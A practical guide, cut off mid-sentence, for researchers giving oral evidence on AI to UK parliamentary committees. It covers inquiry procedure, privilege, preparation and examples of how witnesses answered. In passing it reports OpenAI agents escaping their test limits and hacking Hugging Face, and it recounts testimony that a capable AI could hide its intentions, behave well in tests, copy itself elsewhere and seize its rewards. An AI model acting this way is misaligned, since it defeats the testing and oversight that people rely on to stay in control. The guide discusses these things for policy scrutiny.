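# Giving oral evidence on AI to UK parliamentary committees: preparation and practice

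## How committee inquiries work and how witnesses are chosen

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that examines a policy area and reports on it. To examine artificial intelligence (AI), a UK select committee usually opens an inquiry, a formal investigation of one subject, and asks people outside Parliament for evidence. Some send documents, which become written evidence once the committee formally accepts them. Others give oral evidence by answering the committee's questions at a hearing, which Parliament normally broadcasts and transcribes. Most inquiries end in a report with recommendations, usually addressed to ministers. UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee* tells contributors that these recommendations do not bind the government and that their influence comes partly from the range of evidence behind them.

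### Commons, Lords and joint committees

Commons committees consist of MPs, and most of these committees scrutinise one government department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines the spending, administration and policy of the department of the same name and its public bodies (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Lords committees consist of peers and tend to cover a broad subject instead of a department. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, for example, inquired into AI and copyright and published the government's reply in May 2026 (SCL, *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026).

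Joint committees have members from both Houses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six MPs and six peers, and it can look at any law or policy that affects human rights in the UK. Under that remit, it spent more than a year on AI.

### The stages of an inquiry

The House of Commons *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) describes the usual sequence. The committee picks a topic and publishes a call for evidence with its terms of reference, which are the questions the inquiry is meant to answer. People send in written evidence. The committee then questions witnesses, often in groups called panels, and agrees a report. Ministers should respond for the government within two months. Committees can depart from any part of this sequence. Some inquiries end with a letter or with only the evidence, and there is no set length for an inquiry.

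The Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry into AI regulation roughly followed the pattern, but it began with a hearing. On 2 July 2025 the committee questioned David Leslie, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, and Ravi Naik, a solicitor who specialises in data and AI. The chair, Lord Alton, read out draft terms of reference, which included how far existing UK law protects human rights in relation to AI and what any future legislation would need (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The inquiry formally opened on 25 July, according to the parliamentary record that accompanies UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2025). The deadline for written evidence was 5 September (UK Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*).

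At the next hearing, on 29 October, Lord Alton called it the inquiry's "first public session" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The July hearing was also public and belongs to the same run of evidence. Transcripts number each question, and reports later cite testimony by these numbers. The July hearing ended at question 16, and the October hearing began at question 17.

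The Joint Committee on Human Rights held four more hearings on AI in January and February 2026. The last witness on 25 February was Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, whose session covers questions 99 to 111 in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). The committee published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), more than six months later, on 14 September, having received over 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten oral evidence sessions. By then there was a new prime minister, and Narayan had taken on a larger role while remaining in charge of AI. Members argue in the report that his staying in charge helps to keep the evidence relevant, but they acknowledge many high-profile developments since they stopped taking it. The report came out over fourteen months after Leslie and Naik testified.

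The government response was due on 14 November 2026. Ten campaigners and academics wrote to the prime minister to complain that none had appeared, and Open Rights Group published their letter as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December. There was still no sign of a reply in early December. Ministers are expected to respond within two months, but they can miss that deadline.

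An inquiry can also move much faster. The business committee opened its inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance with a hearing on 13 October 2026 and published a first report 36 days later, on 18 November. A researcher who sends material after the first hearing may find that the committee has already agreed the text of its report.

### Who does what

MPs elect the chairs of Commons committees. At a hearing, the chair introduces the witnesses and decides who speaks when. A witness who thinks a question is unfair or meant for someone else can appeal to the chair. The other members ask most of the questions. Visitors occasionally join them. For example, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, is not a member of the human rights committee but attended its session with Narayan.

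The clerk is the impartial official who runs the committee's staff and advises it on procedure. Witnesses deal mostly with the clerk and staff, who send the invitation, offer a briefing call before the hearing, arrange expenses and adjustments for disabled witnesses, and receive corrections to the transcript. Questions about procedure or legal risk should go to them rather than to an MP's office.

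Some committees also appoint a specialist adviser, an outside expert who helps with one inquiry. The human rights committee appointed Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham who works on law, ethics and informatics. So a researcher writing for a committee of non-specialists may still have one reader who knows the literature well.

### Which committees examine AI after the 2026 reorganisation

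Until the summer of 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was the obvious place to take AI research. It scrutinised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished in July. The Cabinet Office took on some of the department's work. The rest went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as the committee explained in *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

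The Commons changed its committees in September. On the eve of the decision, Research Agenda reported in *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) that the science committee would become the Science and Technology Committee. Its official remit would shrink to the Government Office for Science, roughly what it had been before 2023. The committee was using its new name by 15 October, when it published *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026), and Onwurah was still its chair.

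The business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, has in effect taken over the lead role on AI policy in the Commons. It scrutinises one of the two departments where the AI minister holds a post (the other is the Cabinet Office), and its inquiry into AI is meant to run for a long time.

The Science and Technology Committee still matters, though. It has nine inquiries open, and the witnesses for its forthcoming hearings include ministers responsible for online safety, public health and early education, all far outside its formal remit. It also scrutinises ministers by letter, without calling witnesses. On 4 September, shortly before the change of name, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about an incident in which OpenAI's software agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked what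 reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and gave the minister two weeks to reply.

### Two routes to an invitation

The committee decides whom to invite to a hearing, and no one can apply to appear. Some witnesses come to its notice by writing to it, and members or staff seek out others.

One way to become a witness is to respond to a committee's call for written evidence. According to the House of Commons, committees often read the submissions and then choose people whose submissions interested them or who can fill a gap. Many witnesses, though not all, have submitted written evidence beforehand. Michael Cohen took this route to the Commons science committee in January 2023, when he was a doctoral student at Oxford, which suggests that committees don't only want professors.

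The Commons guidance on what makes a submission useful is fairly specific:

- Answer the terms of reference, but only the parts where there is something to add.
- Keep it short, in plain English, with numbered paragraphs.
- Include facts from the writer's own research, and state what the government should do and why it would help.
- Write something new. A published paper can go in as a reference, but not as the submission itself.
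- Send it early.

Even a good written submission is unlikely to lead to an invitation to give oral evidence. The human rights committee received more than 70 submissions and heard ten witnesses on AI in its last four hearings. A submission still counts as evidence, and members use submissions to work out what to ask ministers.

Byrne's committee invited witnesses directly in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning publicly that the leading firms were gambling with people's lives. Byrne invited him to Parliament within about a week (Koopman, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, 2026). On 22 September, three weeks before the hearing, the committee published its letters to four companies and some possible questions, including whether the law should require safety testing before a model's release (Business, Innovation,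 Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

On the day, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving on the opening panel. Coxon is not listed, which shows that an invitation does not always lead to an appearance, even when the chair has confirmed it to a newspaper.

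In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced that it would issue targeted calls for written evidence as parts of the work came up. It had issued no general call beforehand. Its first report came with one such targeted call, on the UK's part in securing a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, which anyone waiting for a general call would have missed.

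Researchers can do little to prompt a direct approach from a committee beyond having public work that staff can find, but informal contact helps. At the October 2025 human rights hearing, Baroness Kennedy mentioned that members had already held informal discussions with people who knew the field. The science committee has also let outsiders suggest subjects through its "Under the Microscope" exercise, which began in December 2024 and drew more than 300 responses. It asked several researchers who responded to pitch their work in person, and those pitches led to an inquiry into low-energy computing.

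### Who gets invited

The Commons wants to hear from academics, associations, ministers and people with personal experience of a subject. It sends witnesses an anonymous, voluntary survey to find out whether they are representative of the UK population, and asks organisations to think about diversity when they choose whom to send.

The witness lists from the two AI inquiries are a small but informative sample. Of the ten people who spoke about AI to the human rights committee in January and February 2026, four came from technology companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft and the start-up Locai Labs), three came from regulators, and one was the minister. The other two were the head of an advisory firm and a research director at LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory. None of the ten appeared under a university title. The academics had given evidence earlier, Leslie in July, and Sarah Kiden of Southampton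 and Kevin Fong of University College London in October.

Byrne's committee heard witnesses in much the same order in a single afternoon, with researchers and former staff at two o'clock, companies at three and officials at four. It then put the first panel's evidence to the companies. A researcher who goes first can therefore influence the questions that more powerful witnesses have to answer, but gets no second turn to reply.

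The October witness list can be criticised as unbalanced. Companies and officials held seven of the eleven places, and nine of the eleven witnesses were men. No one represented workers, consumers or the groups that the human rights committee thinks AI harms most. The opening panel also seems to have included no sceptic about catastrophic risk, although Koopman noted that others in the industry disputed Coxon's claims. But this was one hearing in an inquiry that the committee intends to keep open, and later panels may be different. A researcher whose view was missing has a reasonable case for writing to the committee to point that out.

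### Summons, oaths, contempt and privilege

Committees invite witnesses, but almost all Commons committees can insist that someone attends or hands over documents, under their power to send for "persons, papers and records". They can also require a witness to answer questions, and can take evidence on oath, which makes the witness subject to the law of perjury. The House of Commons says each of these powers is rarely used. The four AI companies invited in September 2026 all sent someone.

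Any witness, on oath or not, can be in contempt, which means obstructing either House in its work. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt, and the Committee of Privileges can investigate it. An honest mistake is different, and a witness can correct it by telling the committee's staff as soon as possible.

In return, witnesses get parliamentary privilege. No one can use evidence formally given to a committee as the basis of civil or criminal proceedings, against the witness or anybody else. For a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company, this may decide whether to speak at all. The protection has limits:

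- It covers formal evidence only. A submission that its author publishes before the committee does has no privilege, and repeating the same claims to a journalist afterwards is a separate act with its own legal risk.
- It does not keep anything quiet. Oral evidence is almost always public and stays online, so employers, funders and reporters can all find it.
- It does not open every subject. Committees cannot hear evidence about active court cases, and they may refuse or decline to publish defamatory material.
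- It is a rule of UK law. A witness whose contract falls under a foreign court, as an American company's might, should take legal advice on that before the hearing.

Committees can take evidence in private if there is good reason. Witnesses who want this, or who plan to say something that would be legally risky elsewhere, should raise it with the committee staff before the hearing.

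## Preparing between the invitation and the hearing

Committee staff usually send the invitation by email, and the committee then publishes the time of the hearing and the witnesses' names on its website. The AI companies that Byrne's committee called for October 2026 had at least three weeks to prepare, but the University of Southampton tells its researchers to expect short notice. Parliament sets few rules for this period. Most of the detailed advice comes from universities and former witnesses and is not binding.

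### The staff briefing call

A few days before a Commons hearing, staff offer each witness a full briefing by phone or video. According to the House of Commons (2022), they explain where the session takes place, who else is appearing and how to claim expenses, and they test picture and sound for anyone joining remotely. They should also be able to describe informally what the committee is likely to ask, though members can ask about other things. They try to warn witnesses who may need to gather particular information.

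The call is useful for more than logistics. Committee staff also write the background paper that members get before a hearing, sometimes with suggested questions, according to UK Parliament's guide for MPs. The anthropologist Emma Crewe, an occasional witness, tries out ideas on staff. In her account for Research to Action, she says she asks them whether members would be interested in a particular point or have already heard about a particular part of the world. Staff can't give her a full analysis of the members' politics, but she finds them "extremely shrewd about what might work".

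A witness on an AI panel could reasonably ask:

- Which of the published questions will this panel cover, and where does the committee still lack evidence?
- How long does the panel last, and how many people are on it? In October 2026 four researchers shared one hour, so each had about fifteen minutes, including the time members took to ask their questions.
- Does another panel come first? Commons staff may suggest arriving early to hear it, so that the later witnesses can comment.
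- Will the chair want an opening statement?
- What name and job title will the committee publish?

The Commons covers reasonable expenses, which can include travel and caring costs, and staff can sometimes book and pay for tickets in advance. Witnesses should ask before they spend anything. Staff can also help with a British Sign Language interpreter, a step-free route or a quieter entrance. Under the Commons guidance, witnesses can choose to give evidence by video link, but according to UK Parliament's web guide the committee must agree, so it is safer to ask.

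### Where Commons and Lords guidance differ

The latest detailed guidance seems to be from June 2022 for the Commons and May 2018 for the Lords, and both look dated. The Commons guidance still has a section on covid-19, and the House of Lords (2018) asks witnesses to address the chair as "My Lord Chairman", even when she is a woman. The clerk can tell a witness which parts still apply.

| | Commons guidance, 2022 | Lords guide, 2018 |
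|---|---|---|
| Questions in advance | Staff describe likely topics informally | The clerk normally sends a list of questions in the week before |
| Opening statement | Only if the chair asks for one; staff should give warning | The chair may invite one, of less than two minutes |
| Slides and handouts | No slides or presentations | Only by arrangement with the clerk |
| Notes | No mention | Witnesses may refer to them, but should not rely too heavily on prepared answers |
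| Length of session | Usually up to two hours | Generally 40 to 90 minutes |
| Arrival | At Westminster 30 minutes before appearing | Outside the room 10 minutes before, with at least 10 more for security |

The most important difference is that Lords witnesses receive a list of questions. They can prepare an answer to each one, although members may skip some, add others or change the order. Commons witnesses have to compile a similar list from the briefing call and whatever the committee has published. Neither guide covers joint committees, so a witness before the Joint Committee on Human Rights should ask its staff which practice it follows.

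### What to read

Crewe reads every document she can get hold of, including the terms of reference, the evidence already given and previous reports on the topic. For a busy AI inquiry that could take days. A shorter list would be:

1. The terms of reference, or the nearest thing to them. For October's hearing, the list of possible questions from Byrne's committee was the best guide.
2. Earlier transcripts, including those from other inquiries. The same committee, under its old name, questioned Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall in April 2026 for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). It cited that hearing seven months later in its report on AI safety.
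3. Published written evidence, starting with the witness's own and that of the other panellists.
4. Letters between the committee and ministers. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A witness who read this knew that ministers had neither promised a law nor ruled one out.
5. Briefings from the House of Commons Library, which does research for MPs. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, introduced the risks and the disagreements about them in plain terms. It came out the day before October's hearing, so it is worth checking for new material the night before.

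Crewe also looks up each MP's interests, politics and past remarks on the topic, which helps her decide what to explain in depth. Lords committees make part of this easy by publishing members' interests relevant to an inquiry. The Select Committee on Communications and Digital's *Declarations of interest as of October 2024* (2024), from an inquiry into news, lists a former director general of the BBC and a peer with a relative who is a director at Ofcom, the media regulator. A witness who had read it would have known that at least one member did not need to be told how the BBC works.

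### Building a one-page brief

The University of Sussex's *How to work with select committees* advises choosing two or three simple messages and cutting each key point to one or two sentences. The witness's page of notes starts with a short introduction, because chairs often begin there. At one AI hearing, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights opened by asking the witnesses about the founding purpose of their organisations. The key points come next, followed by a few figures, each with its date and source, and a note of anything the witness has decided not to discuss.

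Sussex also recommends keeping oral answers consistent with the written submission, so that the committee can connect the two in its report. This is sensible, but if the facts have changed since the submission, the witness should say so. Witnesses can also stick too closely to their core messages. Repeating the same three points whatever members ask does not help them, and the Lords guide's warning about prepared answers is useful here.

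The witness then writes a card for each likely question, giving the claim, the strongest evidence for it, how confident they are in it, the main objection, and what the government should do.

### An answer card on safety testing

One question the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in September was whether AI companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. A law could require testing and still let companies judge which models it covers, so a good answer deals with both parts.

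The card below is for a witness who favours a legal duty and appears before the committee in December 2026. It refers to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The law should require independent testing of the most capable models before release. The developer should not decide which models count. |
| Strongest evidence | AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to new models before release. |
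| Confidence | High that this gap exists. Moderate that a legal duty would close it. Low on how much harm the testing would prevent. |
| Main objection | Voluntary testing already happens: AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Reply: that does not commit any company to the next test. |
| Action wanted | Ministers should legislate to let AISI test models above a threshold that the government sets, before their release in the UK. |

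The evidence comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's own November report, so members will find it hard to dispute but will learn nothing new from it. A researcher who has tested models should use their own result instead, especially if they found something the developer had missed. The objection comes from a statement in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026).

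The Hugging Face incident is poorly suited as evidence on this question. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the case is more about containment, which the committee lists as a separate gap. If a witness cited it, a member could fairly reply that more testing would not have prevented it.

There is also a harder objection to prepare for. Most leading developers are American or Chinese and therefore outside UK jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges, and models that anyone can download are difficult to control once released. The UK could perhaps require testing before a model is sold here, but that would do little about downloads. A witness who has no good answer should admit it.

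Cut down for speaking, the card becomes:

> Yes, I think the law should require it, and the company shouldn't decide which of its models count. At the moment the AI Security Institute tests new models because companies agree. That can work, as it did when the Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but nothing in UK law obliges a company to hand over the next model. I'm confident of that, but less sure how much harm the testing would prevent. I'd like the government to give the Institute a legal right to test the most capable models before they come out here, with ministers setting the threshold.

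That is just under 100 words, or about 40 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. The answer comes first, so members hear it even if someone interrupts after ten seconds. A witness who opposes a legal duty can use the same five-part structure.

### Employers, funding and company ties

Witnesses should settle before the hearing whether they will speak for themselves or for an employer. Commons staff ask how a witness's name and job title should appear, and an organisation usually chooses its own representative. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's listing for October, Aengus Lynch appeared as "AI Researcher", with no organisation, while the other three on the panel appeared under their current jobs. The next day, the committee described the session as evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, so choosing a job title does not stop a committee from emphasising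 an old one.

Parliament does not seem to have a general rule that witnesses must declare their funding, and the Commons guidance does not include one. The Lords authorities confirmed, in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *select committees business interests*, that witnesses need not declare money from countries the government has identified as threats, and that they had no plans to change this. Members can raise such ties before or during the session.

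It is better for witnesses to volunteer any relevant interests. In *Writing for UK parliament*, a summary of Parliament's advice, the researcher Grundy lists openness about the amounts and sources of funding among the things that make research useful to Parliament. Members also declare interests. In UK Parliament's transcript of a Lords hearing on large language models, Lord Kamall begins by declaring past work with the trade body techUK.

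Financial ties to AI companies are also under scrutiny. In the House of Commons letter that asked about the Hugging Face incident, Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while working for Anthropic, calling it "a clear conflict of interest". For a researcher, the ties worth declaring include grants, consultancy, shares, past jobs, free computing and early access to models. One sentence in the introduction is enough to declare them.

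### Confidential and hazardous material

Some AI research findings, such as a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, are risky to describe in public. The guidance for witnesses has no specific rule on this. Members need to know what failed, how serious the failure was and whether the developer has fixed it. A witness can usually explain all of that in public, and members rarely need the method itself.

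If the committee does need the detail, a witness can request a private session or ask the committee to accept a written document in confidence. Members can read confidential evidence, but the committee does not publish it. The committee does publish anonymous evidence, with the name removed, though UK Parliament warns that this is not failsafe. In a small field like AI safety, it is easier to guess who wrote something.

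The committee decides whether to grant any of these requests, so the witness should get an answer before sending the material. The first conversation with staff should also stay general, because a phone call to the clerk is probably not formal evidence and so may not be covered by privilege. The witness need only say that the material is under contract, or could help an attacker, and ask how to proceed.

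### Checking figures and using AI tools

People repeat numbers more readily than the caveats around them. After the October hearing, the summary attached to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) led with a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. A former OpenAI researcher had attributed that figure to an Anthropic employee. Anyone who plans to use a number like this should be ready to explain whose estimate it is, what exactly it measures and how the person arrived at it.

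Official figures need the same care. In its November report, the business committee cites an estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth, and equates this to "up to £38 billion" of extra output annually. The £38 billion matches only the top of the range. Descriptions of AI models also go out of date quickly. In September, the statement in Lloyd's story described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's most powerful model, and a witness should check that this is still true before repeating it in December.

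None of Parliament's general guidance for witnesses mentions AI tools, whether for drafting a submission or for rehearsing answers. The nearest thing to a rule is in the web guide for both Houses, which says written evidence must be honest and accurate, and its author must be ready to confirm that it truly represents their views, "even if others helped you write it". It seems reasonable to treat a chatbot as one of those others, which would make the witness responsible for any reference it invents. The Australian case in RIMPA's *Parliament Withdraws Submission Containing AI-Generated Inaccuracies* shows that this is a real danger. Individual committees can set their own terms for submissions, so the call for evidence is also worth checking.

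### Getting there

Witnesses appearing in the Palace of Westminster's committee rooms enter through Cromwell Green, while those appearing in Portcullis House, where October's hearing took place, enter from Victoria Embankment. Everyone passes through airport-style security, but witnesses with a letter from the committee can skip the public queue. Southampton suggests arriving 20 minutes early, but the Commons' own figure of 30 is safer. Anyone appearing by video should join at least ten minutes before the start.

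There is no dress code. Committees provide water but not normally food. The door may be shut when witnesses arrive, because committees often meet in private first. In October, Byrne's committee started at 1:15pm and let the public in at 2:00pm.

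## The questions members ask and how to answer them

On 25 January 2023 the Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first public hearing of its inquiry into how to govern AI. The witnesses on the first panel were Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford and co-founder of the company Mind Foundry, who joined by video, and Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student, who attended in person. They answered 54 numbered questions, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), including most of the kinds an AI researcher is likely to face. Some of their answers were good, and others had problems that preparation could have prevented.

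### How questions reach members

Members work from the staff briefing paper and its suggested questions, but they can also ask their own. UK Parliament's *Witnesses and oral evidence*, written for MPs, leaves each committee to decide who asks what and reminds members that the purpose of questioning is to draw out evidence, not to make statements.

In January 2023 most members asked a block of questions on one theme. Dawn Butler asked about bias, Tracey Crouch about future systems and their risks, and Aaron Bell about catastrophe and forecasts. When others wanted to speak, the chair, Greg Clark, said he would "stick with the order that we planned" and take supplementaries (follow-up questions) at the end. Members still interrupted to ask for a definition or a reason. So a witness should expect several connected questions from one member, some interruptions, and then a sudden change of subject.

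Clark opened by saying he had asked ChatGPT to suggest three questions for an inquiry like this one, and that they bore an "uncanny resemblance" to the committee's own. The clerks thought ChatGPT probably had access to the terms of reference. A simpler explanation is that the main questions on a policy topic are easy to guess, and a witness can try the same exercise.

Questions drawn from the witness's own words are harder to predict. Clark based Q15 on Cohen's written submission, and at Q41 Bell picked out "catastrophic" and "existential risk" from the written evidence. A witness rereading a submission should mark the phrases a sceptical MP would pick out.

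### The rules of the room

A Commons hearing gets to the questions quickly because there are no slides and usually no opening statement. Clark went straight to his first question. Lords chairs may start by asking witnesses whom they represent. At a September 2023 hearing on large language models, Neil Lawrence replied that he was a Cambridge professor but "speaking independently", as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records.

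Witnesses don't have to answer every question. Baroness Stowell, who chaired that Lords hearing, said she didn't want every witness to answer every question, "because otherwise we will be here for ever". After Lawrence had explained what a language model is, she asked the other three only whether they disagreed or had something to add, and all of them added something. "I agree, and have nothing to add" is a good answer, and it leaves more time for the questions a witness knows most about.

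A witness who hasn't understood a question should say so. Cohen did this at Q53, and he answered after Katherine Fletcher put her question more simply. A witness can appeal to the chair if a question is unfair, and can offer to write to the committee afterwards if the answer depends on a figure or document that isn't to hand. Neither Osborne nor Cohen offered to write in 54 questions, though they should have for a few of their answers.

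Witnesses appearing by video should give their conclusion before the conditions attached to it, because the connection may fail mid-answer. Osborne's picture froze at Q7 while he was listing the conditions under which AI might help with parole decisions. Clark passed the next question to Cohen, and nobody returned to parole when Osborne came back.

### Definitions

Clark first asked Osborne how he would define AI. Osborne said the government's definition, based on adaptiveness and autonomy, seemed about right. He added that any definition should stop firms from dodging the law by having a person rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. By Q3, Clark had taken this as a "steer" that governance should deal with particular applications, not AI in general.

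That was a good answer because Osborne saw that a question about definitions was really about regulation. But "adaptiveness" means little to someone hearing it for the first time, and a one-sentence example would have helped, such as a spam filter that learns from the emails people report.

The second attempt at a definition went less well. Crouch asked about "transformative AI", and at Q24 Clark asked what it meant. Cohen said people used the term in different ways and offered to talk about "superhuman AI" instead. Osborne said ChatGPT might already count as transformative, then moved on to competition between Google and OpenAI. Crouch had to ask again before Cohen clearly defined superhuman AI as AI that does pretty much any task better than people can. A witness can change the term but should define the new one in the same answer.

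### Forecasts

At Q5 Graham Stringer asked which way AI would go and whether people should be frightened of it. Osborne predicted continued rapid change, though he called prediction "a mug's game", and did not say whether people should be frightened. At Q26 Cohen said superhuman AI would come if investment continued, but he had "no idea" when.

When Bell asked about the next five, 10 and 20 years, Cohen said it was at least several years away, with a small chance of something like it within five years and some chance that it would take another 60. That range is more useful to a committee than "no idea", and it supports his point at Q27 that governments should prepare for the early end of it because they might not get more time.

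Osborne's answer to Bell was better too. He thought AI was unlikely to compete with people at leadership, negotiation or persuasion for at least five years, and said his predictions beyond that were much murkier. The five-year prediction is useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because anyone can check it later.

Claims about what AI can't do also need a date. At Q9 Osborne said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper using scissors and a sticking plaster. Current models can do this easily, so a witness who used the example now would lose credibility with anyone who tested it on one.

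### Requests for examples

At Q17, Stephen Metcalfe asked for specific cases where AI had replaced people instead of helping them work. Cohen answered honestly, "No, I cannot," but then offered the example of horses after the combustion engine. Metcalfe replied that this was only transport, and that people are "a bit more flexible" than horses.

Cohen could have stopped at "no" and suggested asking Osborne, who had studied automation and employment. At Q20 Osborne volunteered an example. In 2013 he and his colleagues had rated fashion modelling 98 per cent likely to be automatable, and people laughed. By 2023 firms were selling digital models to fashion brands.

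General claims tend to prompt these requests. A month later, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from 22 February, Hugh Milward of Microsoft said AI's uses against climate change were limited only by imagination. Stringer asked whether it had actually made a difference. Milward described a project in India that predicts when a heatwave will reach areas with many tin-roofed houses, so that people can lay hessian sacks on the roofs to cool them. Stringer then asked how this differed from what the Met Office already did. A witness who has one good example should use it in the first answer and know what makes it new.

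### Questions outside the witness's knowledge

Butler asked at Q12 about police use of AI in America, where a black man had spent a week in jail over a robbery in a place he had never visited. Cohen called it a very good question and talked at some length about how algorithms, like people, settle on crude explanations. He said only afterwards that he hadn't looked at the algorithms the police use. His remedy, which involved "conditioning predictions" and "leakage", would have meant very little to most of the room.

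The admission should have come first. Osborne was again the better person to ask, because his company was working with Scottish police on tasks such as processing case reports. He began his answer to Butler's next question by mentioning this work, and so also disclosed his commercial interest to the committee.

A witness who doesn't know the answer can occasionally give useful evidence by explaining why. In October 2023 a Lords committee asked Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who had co-written the government's 2017 AI review, whether the national AI strategy was still relevant. She said she could not tell whether a functioning strategy existed, because ministers had disbanded the AI Council she sat on and nobody updated her any more. The committee learned from her answer that the government had lost a source of independent advice.

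### Sceptical challenges

Metcalfe asked two questions at Q35: whether repeatable results could make up for not being able to explain an AI system, and, with a reference to the film *Terminator*, whether people could "just pull the plug". Cohen answered the second question, agreeing that people could pull the plug today, but he thought a much cleverer system would hide its intentions until it had copied itself elsewhere. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked about repeatability again. Cohen said repeatability could work in some settings, but that tests would not help much against a catastrophe.

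He gave no reason for that, although he had supplied one a minute earlier: a system that hides its intentions would also behave well in tests. It would have been better to start with the part Metcalfe cared about:

> Yes, repeatable tests are useful for a system that reads scans or sorts job applications. You learn less from testing a system clever enough to recognise a test, because it could behave well until the test is over. We don't have systems like that today, but I want rules in place before we do.

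This is a 2023 answer. The last sentence would need checking before anyone used it now.

At Q41 Bell compared fears about AI to the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen agreed that the two looked similar at first glance, but said that when academics looked closer, the CERN worry went away and the AI one didn't. He was right to grant the resemblance before explaining the difference. But his answer left out a real disagreement among academics. Nine months later Hall told the Lords flatly that AI was not going to wipe out the human race. Cohen could have said that researchers disagree, and then explained why he held his own view.

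### Requests for a single priority

At Q46, Bell asked Osborne to name the factor that mattered most, and suggested regulation. Osborne agreed that regulation was key, then said the thing to prevent was an arms race between countries and between companies. He had not said what anyone in Britain should do about it, and Clark had to ask what he literally meant by "arms race".

Committees like to ask, often at the end of a panel, which single government action would help most. In April 2026 the Business and Trade Committee's second-to-last question to Lawrence and Hall was which single action would most strengthen the UK in frontier AI (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Lawrence said it was hard to pick one, then proposed that ministers support the Competition and Markets Authority in using its existing powers to make room for smaller firms. His answer named a body and a law, and required little new legislation.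 The next MP to speak said he fully agreed. A witness who has filled in the "action wanted" row of an answer card will have an answer ready.

### Cohen on risks and remedies (Q28–30)

Crouch asked Cohen to expand on the risks AI poses to its users or to people who encounter it in everyday life, and to say how to reduce them. Cohen replied that superhuman AI "could kill everyone".

To explain how, he compared training AI to training an animal with treats. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs to obey, and a bear would probably just take the bag of treats. He ended by saying that a powerful enough AI trained with rewards could seize control of the rewards, then use all the energy it could get to protect them, leaving none for humans.

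At Q29, Crouch pointed out that she had mainly asked how to reduce the risk, and that his answer implied nobody could. Cohen said that it was possible, and Crouch replied, "Thank goodness." Cohen then explained that systems that only make predictions, or that imitate people, shouldn't behave like this, so the law could rule out certain dangerous designs and leave the rest alone. At Q30 he said that "AI" was the wrong thing to regulate, and that the law should target artificial agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world.

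This was probably the most useful policy idea in Cohen's evidence, and the committee might never have heard it if Crouch had moved on. His choice of risk is easier to defend, because Osborne had already covered bias, privacy and jobs, and Crouch had asked for other risks. But she had also asked about everyday life, and Cohen didn't say that he was answering a different question.

Almost everything he needed for a better answer is somewhere in his testimony:

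> Professor Osborne has covered the everyday risks. The risk I study is further off but much worse. A system that plans a long way ahead, and is far more capable than us, could take control of the rewards we train it with, and that could kill everyone. I don't know when we'll have such a system. Parliament can regulate that kind of design now and leave alone the systems that only make predictions.

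That answer takes about half a minute and explains the remedy before a member has to ask for it. The witness would still have time to use the dog example if anyone asked how a machine could want to seize a reward.

### Osborne on facial recognition (Q38–39)

Osborne was separating questions about what AI should do from questions about how to build it well. Merely as an example of something to forbid, he said that police should not use facial recognition and that it "should just be outlawed". Stringer stopped him and asked why.

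"Well, perhaps I have gone too far," Osborne began. In two sentences he went from a ban to saying it was at least something to consider banning, and then to saying the police would have to be very careful in any deployment because bias is so hard to remove. He added that there must be other uses everyone would agree to rule out, but didn't name one.

Backing down was better than defending a claim he couldn't support, but the transcript now contains all three positions, and anyone can quote whichever suits them. His reason, that bias is hard to remove, was also too weak for his first position, a permanent ban. It supports testing and limits, and perhaps a pause, but a permanent ban needs an objection that would still apply to an accurate system, most obviously mass surveillance.

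A witness who does want a ban could say:

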